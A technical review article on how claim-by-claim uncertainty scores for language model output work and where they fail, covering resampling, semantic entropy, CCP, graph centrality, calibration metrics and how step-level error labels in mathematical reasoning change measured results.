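# Where claim-by-claim uncertainty scoring fails: multi-step reasoning, mathematics, translation and creative writing

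## How claim-by-claim uncertainty scoring works and what it assumes

A language model writes text one word, or piece of a word, at a time, picking each from a list of candidates that all have a probability attached. The result can read smoothly and still be wrong. Uncertainty quantification is the field of research that tries to put a number on how far a reader can trust such output. A single number is enough for a one-line answer but much less useful for a long one because, as *U-Space* (2026) notes, one unreliable claim can sit inside an answer that is mostly correct. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical example, in which a model's short biography of Madonna gets the number of her awards wrong in an otherwise ordinary paragraph.

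Researchers have responded by scoring individual claims. A claim, in this literature, is a single statement from a model's output that a checker can mark as right or wrong, such as "Snedden was elected to the Australian Parliament". An uncertainty score is a number meant to be higher when a claim is more likely to be wrong, while a confidence score is meant to be lower.

### From an answer to a set of scores

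*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage pipeline that most of these methods share. They split the answer into units, score each unit, and then use the scores.

A language model usually does the splitting, or claim decomposition, following an instruction to break the text into small, self-contained facts. In the experiments of Bouchard and colleagues, an answer yielded about 25 claims, roughly five per sentence. Two of the researchers checked 410 claims by hand against the 15 answers they came from. One claim misreported its answer, 13 were accurate but made no sense without the surrounding text, and the decomposition had missed three claims. The splitting therefore works well for biographies and encyclopedia-style facts.

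Once each claim has a score, a system can flag the low-scoring claims for the reader, average the scores into one figure for the whole answer, or drop the doubtful claims and have a language model write a new answer from the rest, a procedure called uncertainty-aware decoding. Dropping claims requires a threshold. Developers can choose one by trial and error or use conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to set a threshold that keeps the error rate on new, similar cases below a chosen level on average.

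Most of the research effort has gone into the middle stage, the score itself.

### Support frequency

The simplest score comes from running the same prompt several times and counting how many of the new answers back up the claim. For a claim $c$ and $N$ resampled answers $r_1, \dots, r_N$,

$$\mathrm{support}(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,r_i \Rightarrow c\,]$$

where the arrow stands for entailment (if the answer is true, the claim must be true too) and the bracket counts 1 when the entailment holds and 0 when it does not. In practice a trained model judges entailment. The idea behind the count is that a model tends to repeat what it has learned well and to improvise, differently each time, where it has not.

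In an invented example, a model writes that a little-known chemist was born in Lisbon, studied chemistry, taught in Porto and won a national medal. All five resampled answers support the birthplace and the subject of study, four support the post in Porto, and one supports the medal. The four claims therefore score 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.2, for an average of 0.75. A threshold of 0.5 removes the medal claim and raises the average to 0.93. The other three claims are unchanged and still form a coherent biography, because none of them depends on the medal.

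A common refinement replaces the yes-or-no count with the entailment model's probability, so that a half-supported claim gets partial credit. LUQ, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses only the probabilities of entailment and contradiction and ignores the probability that an answer does neither. Bouchard and colleagues found that plain entailment ranked claims better than LUQ's version in all ten of their combinations of model and dataset. Under plain entailment, an answer that never mentions the medal counts against the claim, so the result suggests that whether an answer mentions a claim carries some information about whether the claim is true, at least in this kind of text.

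### Semantic entropy

Counting agreement is harder when the same fact can appear in many wordings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, dealt with this by grouping sampled answers before measuring how widely they spread. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other. The probability of a meaning $C$, given a question $x$, is the sum of the probabilities of all the wordings $s$ in that group, and semantic entropy is the ordinary entropy of those sums:

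$$P(C \mid x) = \sum_{s \in C} P(s \mid x), \qquad \mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{C} P(C \mid x)\,\log P(C \mid x)$$

Semantic entropy is zero when every answer means the same thing and grows as the answers spread across different meanings. Kuhn and colleagues use the example of asking a model for the capital of France. Suppose it gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Entropy over the three strings is 0.94. Merging the two Paris answers into one meaning with probability 0.9 lowers it to 0.33, which better reflects a model that nearly always gives the right city.

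Semantic entropy works directly for one question with one answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) adapted it to whole paragraphs in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Regenerating each sentence fails because, in a biography, one attempt may turn to the person's family and the next to her profession, so the spread reflects the order of topics. Instead, they split the text into claims, had a language model write questions that each claim would answer, sampled three new answers to every question, and computed semantic entropy over those three plus the original claim. The answers are grouped by meaning, and the share in each group serves as an estimate of its probability. Using natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 if all four answers agree, 0.56 if one differs, and 1.39 if all four differ. A claim's uncertainty score is the average entropy across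 its questions.

### Claim Conditioned Probability

Sampling takes a lot of computation, and anyone who can read a model's word probabilities directly may not need it. But those probabilities mix together three kinds of uncertainty that Fadeeva and colleagues separate: what kind of claim comes next (a person's year of graduation or her field of study), how to word it ("art" or "painting"), and the fact itself ("painting" or "sculpture"). Only uncertainty about the fact bears on whether the claim is true, and Claim Conditioned Probability (CCP) is meant to isolate it.

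For each word, the method takes the model's most likely alternatives, normally ten, substitutes them one at a time, and has an entailment model compare the altered text with the original. An alternative that entails the original counts as the same meaning. One that contradicts it counts as a rival version of the same claim. Anything neutral belongs to some other claim and drops out. The score for the word $x_j$ is then

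$$\mathrm{CCP}(x_j) = \frac{\text{total probability of alternatives that entail the original}}{\text{total probability of alternatives that entail or contradict it}}$$

where the original word itself is among those that entail. Suppose a model is completing a sentence about what an artist studied, and gives "painting" 0.4, "art" 0.1, "sculpture" 0.2, "acting" 0.1, and the last 0.2 to words that would begin a statement about where she studied. The raw probability of "painting" is 0.4, which looks shaky. CCP is (0.4 + 0.1) / (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1), or 0.625. The uncertainty score for the whole claim is 1 minus the product of its word scores, with function words such as "the" fixed at 1. If the only other content word scored 0.9, the claim would come out at 1 − 0.625 × 0.9, about 0.44.

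CCP added only 3 to 8 per cent to the running time on 100 biographies, depending on the size of the entailment model. But it needs access to the word probabilities, which many commercial services restrict.

### Claims and answers as a graph

*Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) returns to resampled answers and represents them and their claims as a network. Each answer and each distinct claim is a point, and a line joins an answer to each claim it entails. A claim's support frequency is the number of lines that reach it divided by the number of answers. In network theory, the number of lines at a point is its "degree centrality". There are other measures of how central a point is, some of which take more of the network into account.

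The one that did best for Jiang and colleagues is closeness centrality, which is high when a claim is a short walk from everything else. With $m$ answers and $n$ claims, and $d(c,v)$ for the number of lines on the shortest path from claim $c$ to point $v$, Bouchard and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{closeness}(c) = \frac{m + 2(n-1)}{\sum_{v \neq c} d(c,v)}$$

The numerator is the smallest total distance possible, so a claim that every answer supports scores 1. Only one answer in five supports the claim about the chemist's medal, so its support frequency is 0.2 whichever answer that is. Its closeness is 11/19, or 0.58, if that answer also mentions the post in Porto, but 11/21, or 0.52, if it is the one answer that leaves Porto out. Closeness is therefore lower for a claim when the answers that support it omit common claims. Jiang and colleagues found that false claims lay farther from other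 claims in their graphs than true ones did.

### Calibration and ranking

A score can be good in two quite different ways. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed share of correct cases: of the claims that get 0.8, about 80 per cent should be true. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap. It sorts $N$ claims into bins $B_1, \dots, B_k$ by confidence, takes the difference between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the differences, weighted by bin size:

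$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{|B_j|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_j) - \mathrm{conf}(B_j)\bigr|$$

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well confidence scores rank correct claims above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

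An example with ten claims shows the difference between calibration, measured here by ECE, and ranking, measured by AUROC. Five claims have confidence 0.9, and four of those are correct. The other five have confidence 0.6, and two of those are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2, so ECE is 0.15. For AUROC, there are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a correct and a wrong claim. The correct claim scores higher in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong claim scores higher in 2. Counting each tie as half gives 17/24, or 0.71. Halving every score preserves the order, so AUROC stays at 0.71, but ECE rises to 0.225. Giving every claim 0.6, the overall share of correct claims, reduces ECE to 0 but also reduces AUROC to 0.5, because the scores no longer distinguish correct claims from wrong ones. Filtering therefore needs good ranking, while a user who acts on a score of "80 per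 cent" needs good calibration.

Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) point out in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* that what AUROC measures also depends on which claims are compared. When claims from many answers are pooled, a score can do well by telling easy questions from hard ones. Comparing claims only within the same answer tests whether the score can find the incorrect claims in a given text, which is the purpose of claim-level scoring. A method may do well on the pooled comparison and poorly on the within-answer one.

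### What the tests have found, and on what text

Bouchard and colleagues ran the broadest comparison so far, testing five models (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick) on prompts for biographies of 500 people and for facts about 400 chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. For each prompt, they generated one answer to score and resampled ten more. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether each claim was true by comparing it with the matching Wikipedia article, following FActScore, a procedure that Min and colleagues published in 2023. The ranges below show AUROC across the five models for the best variant of each kind of score.

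| Claim score | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Support by resampled answers | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Graph centrality | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Agreement among answers to questions made from the claim | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Confidence the model states when asked | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 |

Support by resampled answers came within 0.01 of the best score in all ten combinations. With ten resampled answers, it takes 11 extra model calls per prompt, compared with about 31 for the graph, and the first five answers provide most of the benefit of resampling. Jiang and colleagues had reported a larger advantage for closeness, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90 on biographies, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for support frequency. The baseline probably explains part of the difference. Their version counts whole answers, so many claims tie, while Bouchard and colleagues average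 probabilities, which breaks the ties. Jiang and colleagues' scores may also be higher partly because they pooled claims from several answers, including one-off claims that are presumably easy to doubt.

Semantic entropy fell furthest short of its reputation. Farquhar and colleagues had measured an average AUROC of 0.79 on sentence-length answers, and the method also beat its rivals on 150 claims from GPT-4 biographies. In the later comparison, its AUROC for scoring claims was only 0.54 to 0.63. Bouchard and colleagues attribute the lower scores to claim size, because Farquhar and colleagues used larger chunks that each held several facts, and very small claims work poorly as answers to questions.

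None of these figures is close to perfect ranking, since even an AUROC of 0.79 means that about one in five pairs of a true and a false claim is in the wrong order. Filtering by score can still help. When Bouchard and colleagues discarded the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of true claims rose from 0.72 to about 0.90. Calibration was more of a problem. Support by resampled answers had an ECE of 0.10 to 0.15 on biographies. PageRank, another centrality measure, ranked those claims tolerably, with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.77, but its ECE was between 0.63 and 0.78, so its values can't be used as probabilities.

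A simple average of the claim scores worked best overall as a single score for each answer. Using the lowest claim score instead reduced the correlation between the answer's score and its share of true claims by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. In a biography, one doubtful claim is weak evidence about the rest.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from factual writing, such as biographies. Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP only on biographies, though in four languages. On the English biographies, with FActScore labels, CCP reached an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.71, compared with 0.54 to 0.64 for raw probability. Jiang and colleagues used prompts for biographies and for paragraphs of facts about entities with Wikipedia pages. More recent work also focuses on factual accuracy. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) aims to improve factual answers to information-seeking questions, and *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026)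 targets text that is coherent but factually inaccurate. The closest to an exception is a set of elementary-school arithmetic problems, one of the five datasets that Farquhar and colleagues used for short answers. The model replied in one sentence and the score covered the whole reply, so the test did not assess separate steps of working.

Claim scores are tested mostly on encyclopedic facts because testing takes thousands of claims with known truth values, which an encyclopedia easily supplies. The labels are still imperfect. Fadeeva and colleagues found that FActScore agreed with human annotators on 77 per cent of a sample of 100 claims. When Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o regrade a sample of their claims, it matched the original grader 89 to 92 per cent of the time. Amit and colleagues argue that such errors can badly distort the measured quality of a score, especially when the labels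 and the scores err in the same direction. They built their own benchmark from tasks with exactly one correct output so that it needs no judge.

### Four assumptions

The pipeline works on factual text because of properties that the methods take for granted. They assume that a checker can judge each claim on its own, that errors can be counted separately, that every claim is either right or wrong, and that disagreement between samples is a sign of error.

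Claim-by-claim scoring assumes that a checker can judge each claim alone. *Think Through Uncertainty* includes this in its definition of a claim, which must be "independently verifiable". Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that their decomposition assumes separable claims, and that this may not hold for real text. The 13 claims out of 410 that needed their surrounding text show a mild form of the problem, even in material that suits the method. The scores also depend on isolating the claim. When Fadeeva and colleagues let the entailment model read the whole preceding sentence instead of just the claim, AUROC fell by more than 0.07. The problem is worse for a line of algebra such as "so x = 4", which can't be checked without the equation above it.

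**The method assumes that errors are separate.** An average over claims, an ECE and an AUROC all count each claim separately. In the chemist's biography, the false claim about a medal is one of four claims, and deleting it corrects the text. But suppose a calculation has a wrong sum in its second line, and five more lines follow validly from the result. The pipeline has no rule for whether this is one mistake or six, so someone has to decide. Deleting the wrong line would also leave the five later lines without a basis.

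**Claim-by-claim scoring assumes that every claim is right or wrong.** Jiang and colleagues and Bouchard and colleagues both had a model label some claims as subjective, and left those out of the evaluation because nobody could verify them. This removes an occasional claim from a biography, such as "she was an inspiring teacher", but it would remove most of a short story. Translation falls between these two cases, since a translated sentence may be accurate but stiff, or fluent but slightly inaccurate.

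**Disagreement is a sign of error.** This assumption can fail in either direction. Farquhar and colleagues state that semantic entropy catches only confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. A model that has absorbed a common misconception, or that makes the same reasoning mistake every time, will give the same wrong answer in every sample and look certain. Support frequency misses these errors too.

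The opposite failure occurs when sampled answers disagree even though the claim is correct. Bouchard and colleagues give the example of the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor. When the claim is turned into the question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", sampled answers may include comedian, writer, presenter, actress or singer. All five are true, but their variety makes the correct claim look doubtful. A request for a poem creates the same problem, with far more than five acceptable replies.

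## What counts as an error when a step rests on a wrong one

A step in a chain of reasoning is a single move, such as rewriting an equation. Its premises are the earlier steps and the parts of the question that it relies on. Calling a step correct can mean either that it follows from its premises or that what it says is true. In a biography the difference hardly matters, because a claim like "she taught in Porto" relies on nothing else in the text. In a calculation, a step can meet one standard and fail the other from the first mistake onwards.

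### Native and propagated errors

You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, illustrate this with a short piece of algebra. The question supplies the equation x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, and a model's solution includes these steps:

| Step | Statement | Follows from its premises? | True for the original equation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | x/(3x − 7) = 3/5 | No | No |
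| 4 | 5x = 9x − 20 | No | No |
| 5 | x = 5 | Yes | No |

Step 3 is ungrounded, meaning it conflicts with the information in the question, because the model copied 2/5 as 3/5. Step 4 is invalid, because cross-multiplying the miscopied equation gives 5x = 9x − 21 and the model wrote 20 instead of 21. Step 5 contains no mistake of its own, since 5x = 9x − 20 does give x = 5. But the original equation leads to 5x = 6x − 14, so the right answer is x = 14. Fixing only the arithmetic in step 4 would change the answer to 5.25, which is still wrong.

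Steps 3 and 4 are native errors, which are mistakes made in the step itself. Step 5 is a propagated error: it follows validly from its premises, but at least one of them is wrong. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, call this an accumulation error. They count a step as correct only if it has no mistake of its own and all its premises are correct too. If $P_i$ is the set of earlier steps that step $s_i$ relies on, the rule is

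$$\mathrm{sound}(s_i) = \mathrm{valid}(s_i) \;\wedge \bigwedge_{s_j \in P_i} \mathrm{sound}(s_j)$$

where "valid" means that the step follows from its premises, including whatever it takes from the question. A native error fails the first condition. A propagated error meets the first and fails the second. Step 4 fails both, and under these definitions it counts as native. The rule also carries forward, so if a sixth step used x = 5 to work out that 3x − 7 = 8, that step would be a propagated error as well.

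A step can be true even when the reasoning behind it is wrong. A model may drop a minus sign in one line, drop a second one later, and still reach the right number. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, had mathematicians check model-written solutions whose final answers were correct. The share with a mistake in the working rose with difficulty, from 3.5 per cent for grade-school problems to 51.8 per cent for the hardest set, which came from Olympiad-level competitions.

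A statement that doesn't follow from the premises isn't necessarily false. You et al. give the example of "Sarah lives in Philadelphia", which a passage about Sarah's evening run neither supports nor rules out. The proof checker in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) labels a step "open" if it can't justify the step, and "flawed" only if it can point to an explicit flaw. Its instructions also forbid passing a step by substituting a different proof of the same conclusion, so a true statement with a bad argument stays unverified.

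### Three ways to label the steps

To test an uncertainty score, researchers need a label for each step, and they must decide how to treat the steps that follow a mistake.

The simplest policy is to mark the first error and stop. ProcessBench labels each of its 3,400 solutions with the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if there is none. Zheng and colleagues explain the choice with a solution that computes x = 2 where it should have x = 3. The later lines may obey every rule of algebra while using the wrong value, so it is hard to say whether each is correct. Even finding the first error takes some judgement. Three annotators with doctoral-level mathematics checked each solution, and up to two more checked it if the first three disagreed. The researchers discarded about 30 per cent of solutions because no three annotators agreed. Among the solutions they kept from the hardest set, the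 first three annotators had agreed on 80 per cent of the error-free ones but only 48 per cent of those with an error.

PRM800K, a set of 800,000 labels for steps in model-written solutions, mostly follows the same policy. Zheng and colleagues note that the complete solutions in the second phase of its test set all end at the first wrong step, so they could count only the 90 complete solutions from the first phase as test cases for finding errors. First-error labels remain common in 2026. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) describes a checker that must name the first incorrect step. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the predicted error is the first step with a score below 0.5, so later scores don't affect the result.

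A stricter policy also marks every step that depends on the mistake. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) hired mathematicians to label 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to recent competition problems, and told them to mark a step wrong if it contained a mistake or derived from one. The researchers rejected "error carried forward" grading, in which an examiner gives credit for sound working from an earlier wrong result, because a contestant gets full marks only when the entire solution is right. The annotators marked 42 per cent of the steps wrong. ClaimTrees, an artificial dataset built by You and colleagues, follows a similar principle. Its chains apply rules such as "if I have AZ, I can derive DG". The researchers delete one of the rules, and the step that needed it counts as unsound, as does every step after it.

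In ClaimTrees each step relies on the one before, so every step after an error depends on it. In other kinds of reasoning, some later steps may not. You and colleagues also made a dataset from recipes, in which they remove an ingredient and mark as wrong only the steps that need it, directly or indirectly. In an omelette recipe with no cilantro, the first seven steps are to chop the cilantro, crack an egg, take a tomato, add pepper, add the cilantro, cut the tomato and beat the contents of the bowl. The two cilantro steps are wrong, and so is the beating, because the bowl should contain cilantro by then. The other four are fine. If every step after an error counted as wrong, all seven would be wrong, because the first one is.

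The remaining option is to judge each step given its premises. Mukherjee and colleagues did this for their PERL dataset, labeling each step as correct, a native error or an accumulation error. They used OpenAI's o1-preview model to assign the labels, then checked a tenth of the data by hand and found problems with the error labels in 5 of 71 samples. They say earlier work had dealt with accumulation errors only by discarding everything after the first mistake. A checking prompt in *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) is similar but lacks the third label. It instructs the model to consider only the move from the preceding steps to the next one, so x = 5 should pass.

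*PRMBench* fits none of these neatly. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built it by having GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K to include errors. The average solution has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong, the first at about step 8. If every step from there on counted as wrong, there would be six or seven wrong steps, so the labels apply to individual steps. But they don't consistently record whether a step follows from its premises. Redundant steps also count as errors, although Song and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy does not affect correctness.

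In one of their examples, the same label covers several different kinds of step. The problem is to find the value of a product of cosine terms, which is 1/8, and steps 8 to 15 are labelled wrong. Step 9 states the standard formula for adding two sines, which is true but doesn't help with a product. Step 12 gets the values of a sine and a cosine wrong, which is a native error. Step 13 validly simplifies the result to √2, so it is a propagated error. Step 15 gives the correct answer without having derived it. A confidence score that treated these four steps differently might be working well, but the benchmark would penalise it.

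The labels used to train step checkers can have yet another meaning. A process reward model is trained to score each step of a solution. Zheng and colleagues describe one, Math-Shepherd, whose training labels estimate how often a step leads to the correct final answer. Pandit and colleagues object that such scores reflect only whether a step could still lead to a right answer. A wrong step would get a good label if the model usually corrects it later, and a true step would get a bad label if it begins an approach that usually fails.

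### What the choice does to a score

Suppose step 4 of a ten-step solution is wrong, and every later step follows validly but depends on it. A model's confidence is 0.95 on steps 1 to 3, 0.60 on step 4 and 0.97 on steps 5 to 10. The drop at step 4 signals a problem that the later scores do not reflect.

AUROC is the share of pairs, each made up of one correct step and one wrong step, in which the correct step has higher confidence. If only step 4 counts as wrong, all nine correct steps have higher confidence than its 0.60, so AUROC is 9/9, or 1. If steps 4 to 10 all count as wrong, there are 3 × 7 = 21 pairs. Steps 1 to 3 have higher confidence than step 4 but lower confidence than steps 5 to 10, so AUROC is 3/21, about 0.14, which is far worse than guessing.

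Now take a score that ignores the content and simply falls by the same amount at each step. The table compares the two.

| Treatment of steps 5 to 10 | Datasets with this kind of label | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of step position alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | ProcessBench, most of PRM800K | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 |
| Not wrong in themselves | PERL, if only native errors count | 9/9 = 1 | 3/9 = 0.33 |
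| Wrong | Hard2Verify, ClaimTrees | 3/21 = 0.14 | 21/21 = 1 |

When every step from the first error on counts as wrong, the wrong steps always come last, so a score can get full marks just by rating later steps as more likely to be wrong. Leaving out the steps after the first error has the same effect within a single solution, because the only wrong step left is the last one. ProcessBench avoids this by grading the predicted location of the first error instead of computing AUROC over steps. Its main figure is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on flawless ones, so a checker that passes everything scores 0. Studies that use AUROC with the stricter labels need to report the AUROC of step position alone, as an October 2026 experiment on models' stated confidence does.

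Calibration changes just as sharply. With a separate bin for each of the three confidence values, ECE is 0.09 if only step 4 counts as wrong and 0.66 if steps 4 to 10 all do, even though the model's confidence scores are the same in both cases. A score of 0.97 is reasonable as confidence that a line follows from the previous one, but very bad as confidence that the line is true.

A good ranking also doesn't guarantee that the error gets flagged. The solution's lowest confidence is 0.60, so it would pass as entirely correct with the cut-off of 0.5 from *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*. Only a cut-off above 0.60 would catch the error.

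These differences affect many steps in practice. Zheng and colleagues found that many first errors occur within the first four steps of solutions to grade-school and high-school competition problems. Flawed solutions to the high-school competition problems had 6.8 steps on average, so the rule for labeling later steps may determine the labels of half the steps or more.

### Matching the labels to the use

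Marking the first error is usually enough for someone who plans to redo the work, because it shows where to restart and the later steps will change anyway. A teacher or developer studying what kinds of mistakes a model makes needs native-error labels on every step, because a first-error label on the algebra example would record the miscopied fraction and miss the bad multiplication. Native-error labels also give the fairest test of whether a model's confidence responds to its own mistakes.

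Deciding which steps to keep is harder. A filter that removed only native errors would delete steps 3 and 4 of the algebra but keep x = 5, which would then be unsupported. Removing everything after the first error would be safe, but it would discard four good steps from the omelette recipe. Labels for this purpose should mark a step wrong if it is a native error or relies on one, so somebody has to work out which steps rely on which. You et al. report that datasets of naturally occurring reasoning don't always record error propagation, so this use has the least suitable test data.

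All three policies agree on whether a solution contains any error, because a propagated error can't exist without an earlier native one. Judging a whole solution this way requires every step to be right, which is much stricter than requiring a high share of correct steps. In *Hard2Verify*, more than half of the steps that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout. An every-step standard suits a proof but is too strict for a reader who only wants the final number, since Zheng and colleagues' results show that many correct answers come with flawed working.

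Pandit and colleagues tested checkers on all three uses with the same human labels, scoring them from 0 to 100 by the harmonic mean of accuracy on correct and incorrect items. GPT-5 scored 85.8 at labelling each step, 89.5 at judging whole solutions and 69.7 at naming the first error. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.1, 85.5 and 52.5 respectively. A checker can label most steps correctly and recognise that a solution is flawed, yet often misidentify the first error.

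A model that is good at finding wrong steps may not be good at choosing answers. Song and colleagues had process reward models pick the best of eight solutions to each problem, and compared the results with the same models' scores on PRMBench. Math-Shepherd scored 47.0 on PRMBench, below the 50 expected from random guessing, but it picked correct answers about as often as a model that scored 65.5. Across seven models on two competition-level problem sets, the rank correlation between PRMBench score and accuracy at picking answers was −0.05. With more models and two more problem sets, the correlation was still weak, at 0.28. The models' picking accuracies were close together, so small differences could easily change their ranking, but the results give little reason to treat a step-level score as a measure of whether to trust the answer.

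## Whether confidence falls after an early mistake

In the ten-step example above, the model's confidence was low at the wrong step and high again afterwards. It recovers because of the way language models produce text. The drop at the error is less dependable. Researchers have found a drop in confidence there when they measure it from a model's word probabilities, but almost no drop when they ask the model how confident it is.

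### How a wrong number makes its consequences likely

A language model predicts each word from the question and the prefix, which is everything it has written so far. It uses a wrong number in the prefix the same way it uses a right one.

Suppose a shop has 17 boxes of 24 pencils, gives away 58 pencils and packs the rest into bags of ten. The correct working is 17 × 24 = 408, which leaves 350 pencils and fills 35 bags. For the product, an imaginary model gives 408 a probability of 0.55, 398 a probability of 0.35, and one other number the remaining 0.10. If it samples from those probabilities, it will write 398 about one time in three. The obvious continuation is then 340 pencils and 34 bags.

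| What the model writes | Probability of the result, given the prefix | Entropy over possible results | Share of fresh attempts with the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 24 = 398 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 398 − 58 = 340 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| 340 ÷ 10 = 34 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.34 |

Entropy here means ordinary entropy over the candidates for the next word, with each number counted as one word for simplicity. In this example, both word-level signals point to the error in the first line, then return to normal even though the later steps are still wrong.

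The 0.98 is a correct answer to a narrow question, namely how likely 340 is after 398. How likely the model was to arrive at 340 before it had written anything is a different quantity. If $v$ stands for the possible values of the first product, and only 398 leads to 340, then

$$P(340 \mid \text{question}) = \sum_{v} P(v \mid \text{question})\,P(340 \mid \text{question}, v) = 0.35 \times 0.98 \approx 0.34$$

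Resampling can estimate either quantity, depending on where it starts. If a developer keeps 398 in place and regenerates the second line ten times, nine or ten of the new lines will contain 340, and the support frequency will be close to 1. If the developer starts again from the question, only three or four attempts in ten will reach 340, and the low support will expose the error. Starting again takes more computation because it regenerates the whole solution, and it works only because this model usually gets the product right.

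Stated confidence also depends on what the prompt asks. When a prompt asks for a percentage after each line, the model predicts it from the preceding text, as it does any other text. After 398 − 58 = 340, "97 per cent" would be a sensible reply if the prompt asks about that line alone, but not if it asks about all the lines so far, because the chance that they are all right can't be higher than the chance that the first one is.

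### Consistent stories and separate questions

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) presents three sets of questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly and then justified with at least one false claim. When asked separately, ChatGPT could identify 67 per cent of its own mistakes and GPT-4 could identify 87 per cent. The paper concludes that the models over-commit to early errors and then make mistakes that they otherwise wouldn't, a pattern it calls hallucination snowballing. Both models are now old, but newer methods still rely on the difference between what a model writes in context and what it accepts as true out of context.

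One of them is Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification (IUQ). Fan and colleagues observe that long answers may differ between samples but rarely contradict themselves, because the model predicts each word from the text before it. In their example, a model gets a historical figure's profession wrong and then invents a life story to match. Several sampled biographies resemble one another, although all rest on false information. Checking a biography for internal contradictions would therefore find nothing wrong, and comparing the biographies would reveal too little disagreement. But when the researchers ask about the profession in a separate session, the model's answers disagree.

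IUQ therefore turns each claim into up to three short questions, has the model answer them without seeing the biography, and asks it what percentage of the answers contradict the claim or those before it. One minus the average contradiction is the claim's "faithfulness". The method then carries low faithfulness forward, so that a claim soon after a contradicted one also becomes more suspect, with a weight that shrinks exponentially with distance. Finally it combines the result with support frequency. (The published formula multiplies the two, which taken literally gives a claim with no support an uncertainty of zero, so the tested version presumably reverses the support term.)

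Across six models, IUQ's average AUROC on biographies was 0.864, compared with 0.833 for support frequency and 0.841 for closeness centrality. On a wider range of topics it was 0.740, compared with 0.723 and 0.714 for the other two. IUQ used about 47 per cent more tokens (the words and word pieces that models process) than the graph method. Carrying doubt forward contributed little of the gain. On the four models on which Fan and colleagues tested variants, AUROC on biographies was 0.849 without carrying doubt forward, 0.856 with the shrinking weight, and 0.812 when doubt accumulated without shrinking.

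Those results make sense for biographies, where most claims don't rely on the one before. Arithmetic would need a different rule, because a wrong product makes the number of bags calculated from it just as wrong, however many lines separate them. A weight that shrinks with distance would make later lines look reliable too soon. Asking separate questions should still help, since "What is 17 × 24?" has the same answer whatever the model wrote earlier, but Fan and colleagues tested this only on factual text.

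### Stated confidence at the first error

The most direct and most recent test of stated confidence in mathematics is *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026). Theron had four open models of 7 to 15 billion parameters work through school and competition problems step by step. After every step, the model gave a percentage for its confidence in that step alone and another for its confidence that all the steps so far were correct. Each model tried 400 or 550 problems eight times each, for a total of 15,200 attempts.

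The analysis covers only problems that a model solved in between 15 and 85 per cent of its attempts, which leaves out problems that were beyond the model. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the first wrong step in each attempt. It saw the reference solution but not the percentages, and its instructions excluded propagated errors, so it reported only native ones. It found the exact step in 85 of 100 flawed solutions from ProcessBench and agreed with Theron's blind reading in 28 of 30 cases. The final set contained 2,017 solutions with an error.

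| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 (14.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions with an error | 489 | 701 | 761 | 66 |
| Confidence in the first wrong step | 95.3% | 97.6% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Confidence at that point that all steps so far are correct | 95.1% | 97.2% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| Average of the same figure in error-free solutions | 95.5% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| First errors with a fall of 10 points or more | 1.6% | 8.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
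| AUROC of step position alone | 0.692 | 0.708 | 0.739 | 0.706 |
| AUROC of confidence, same position only | 0.537 | 0.561 | 0.525 | 0.500 |

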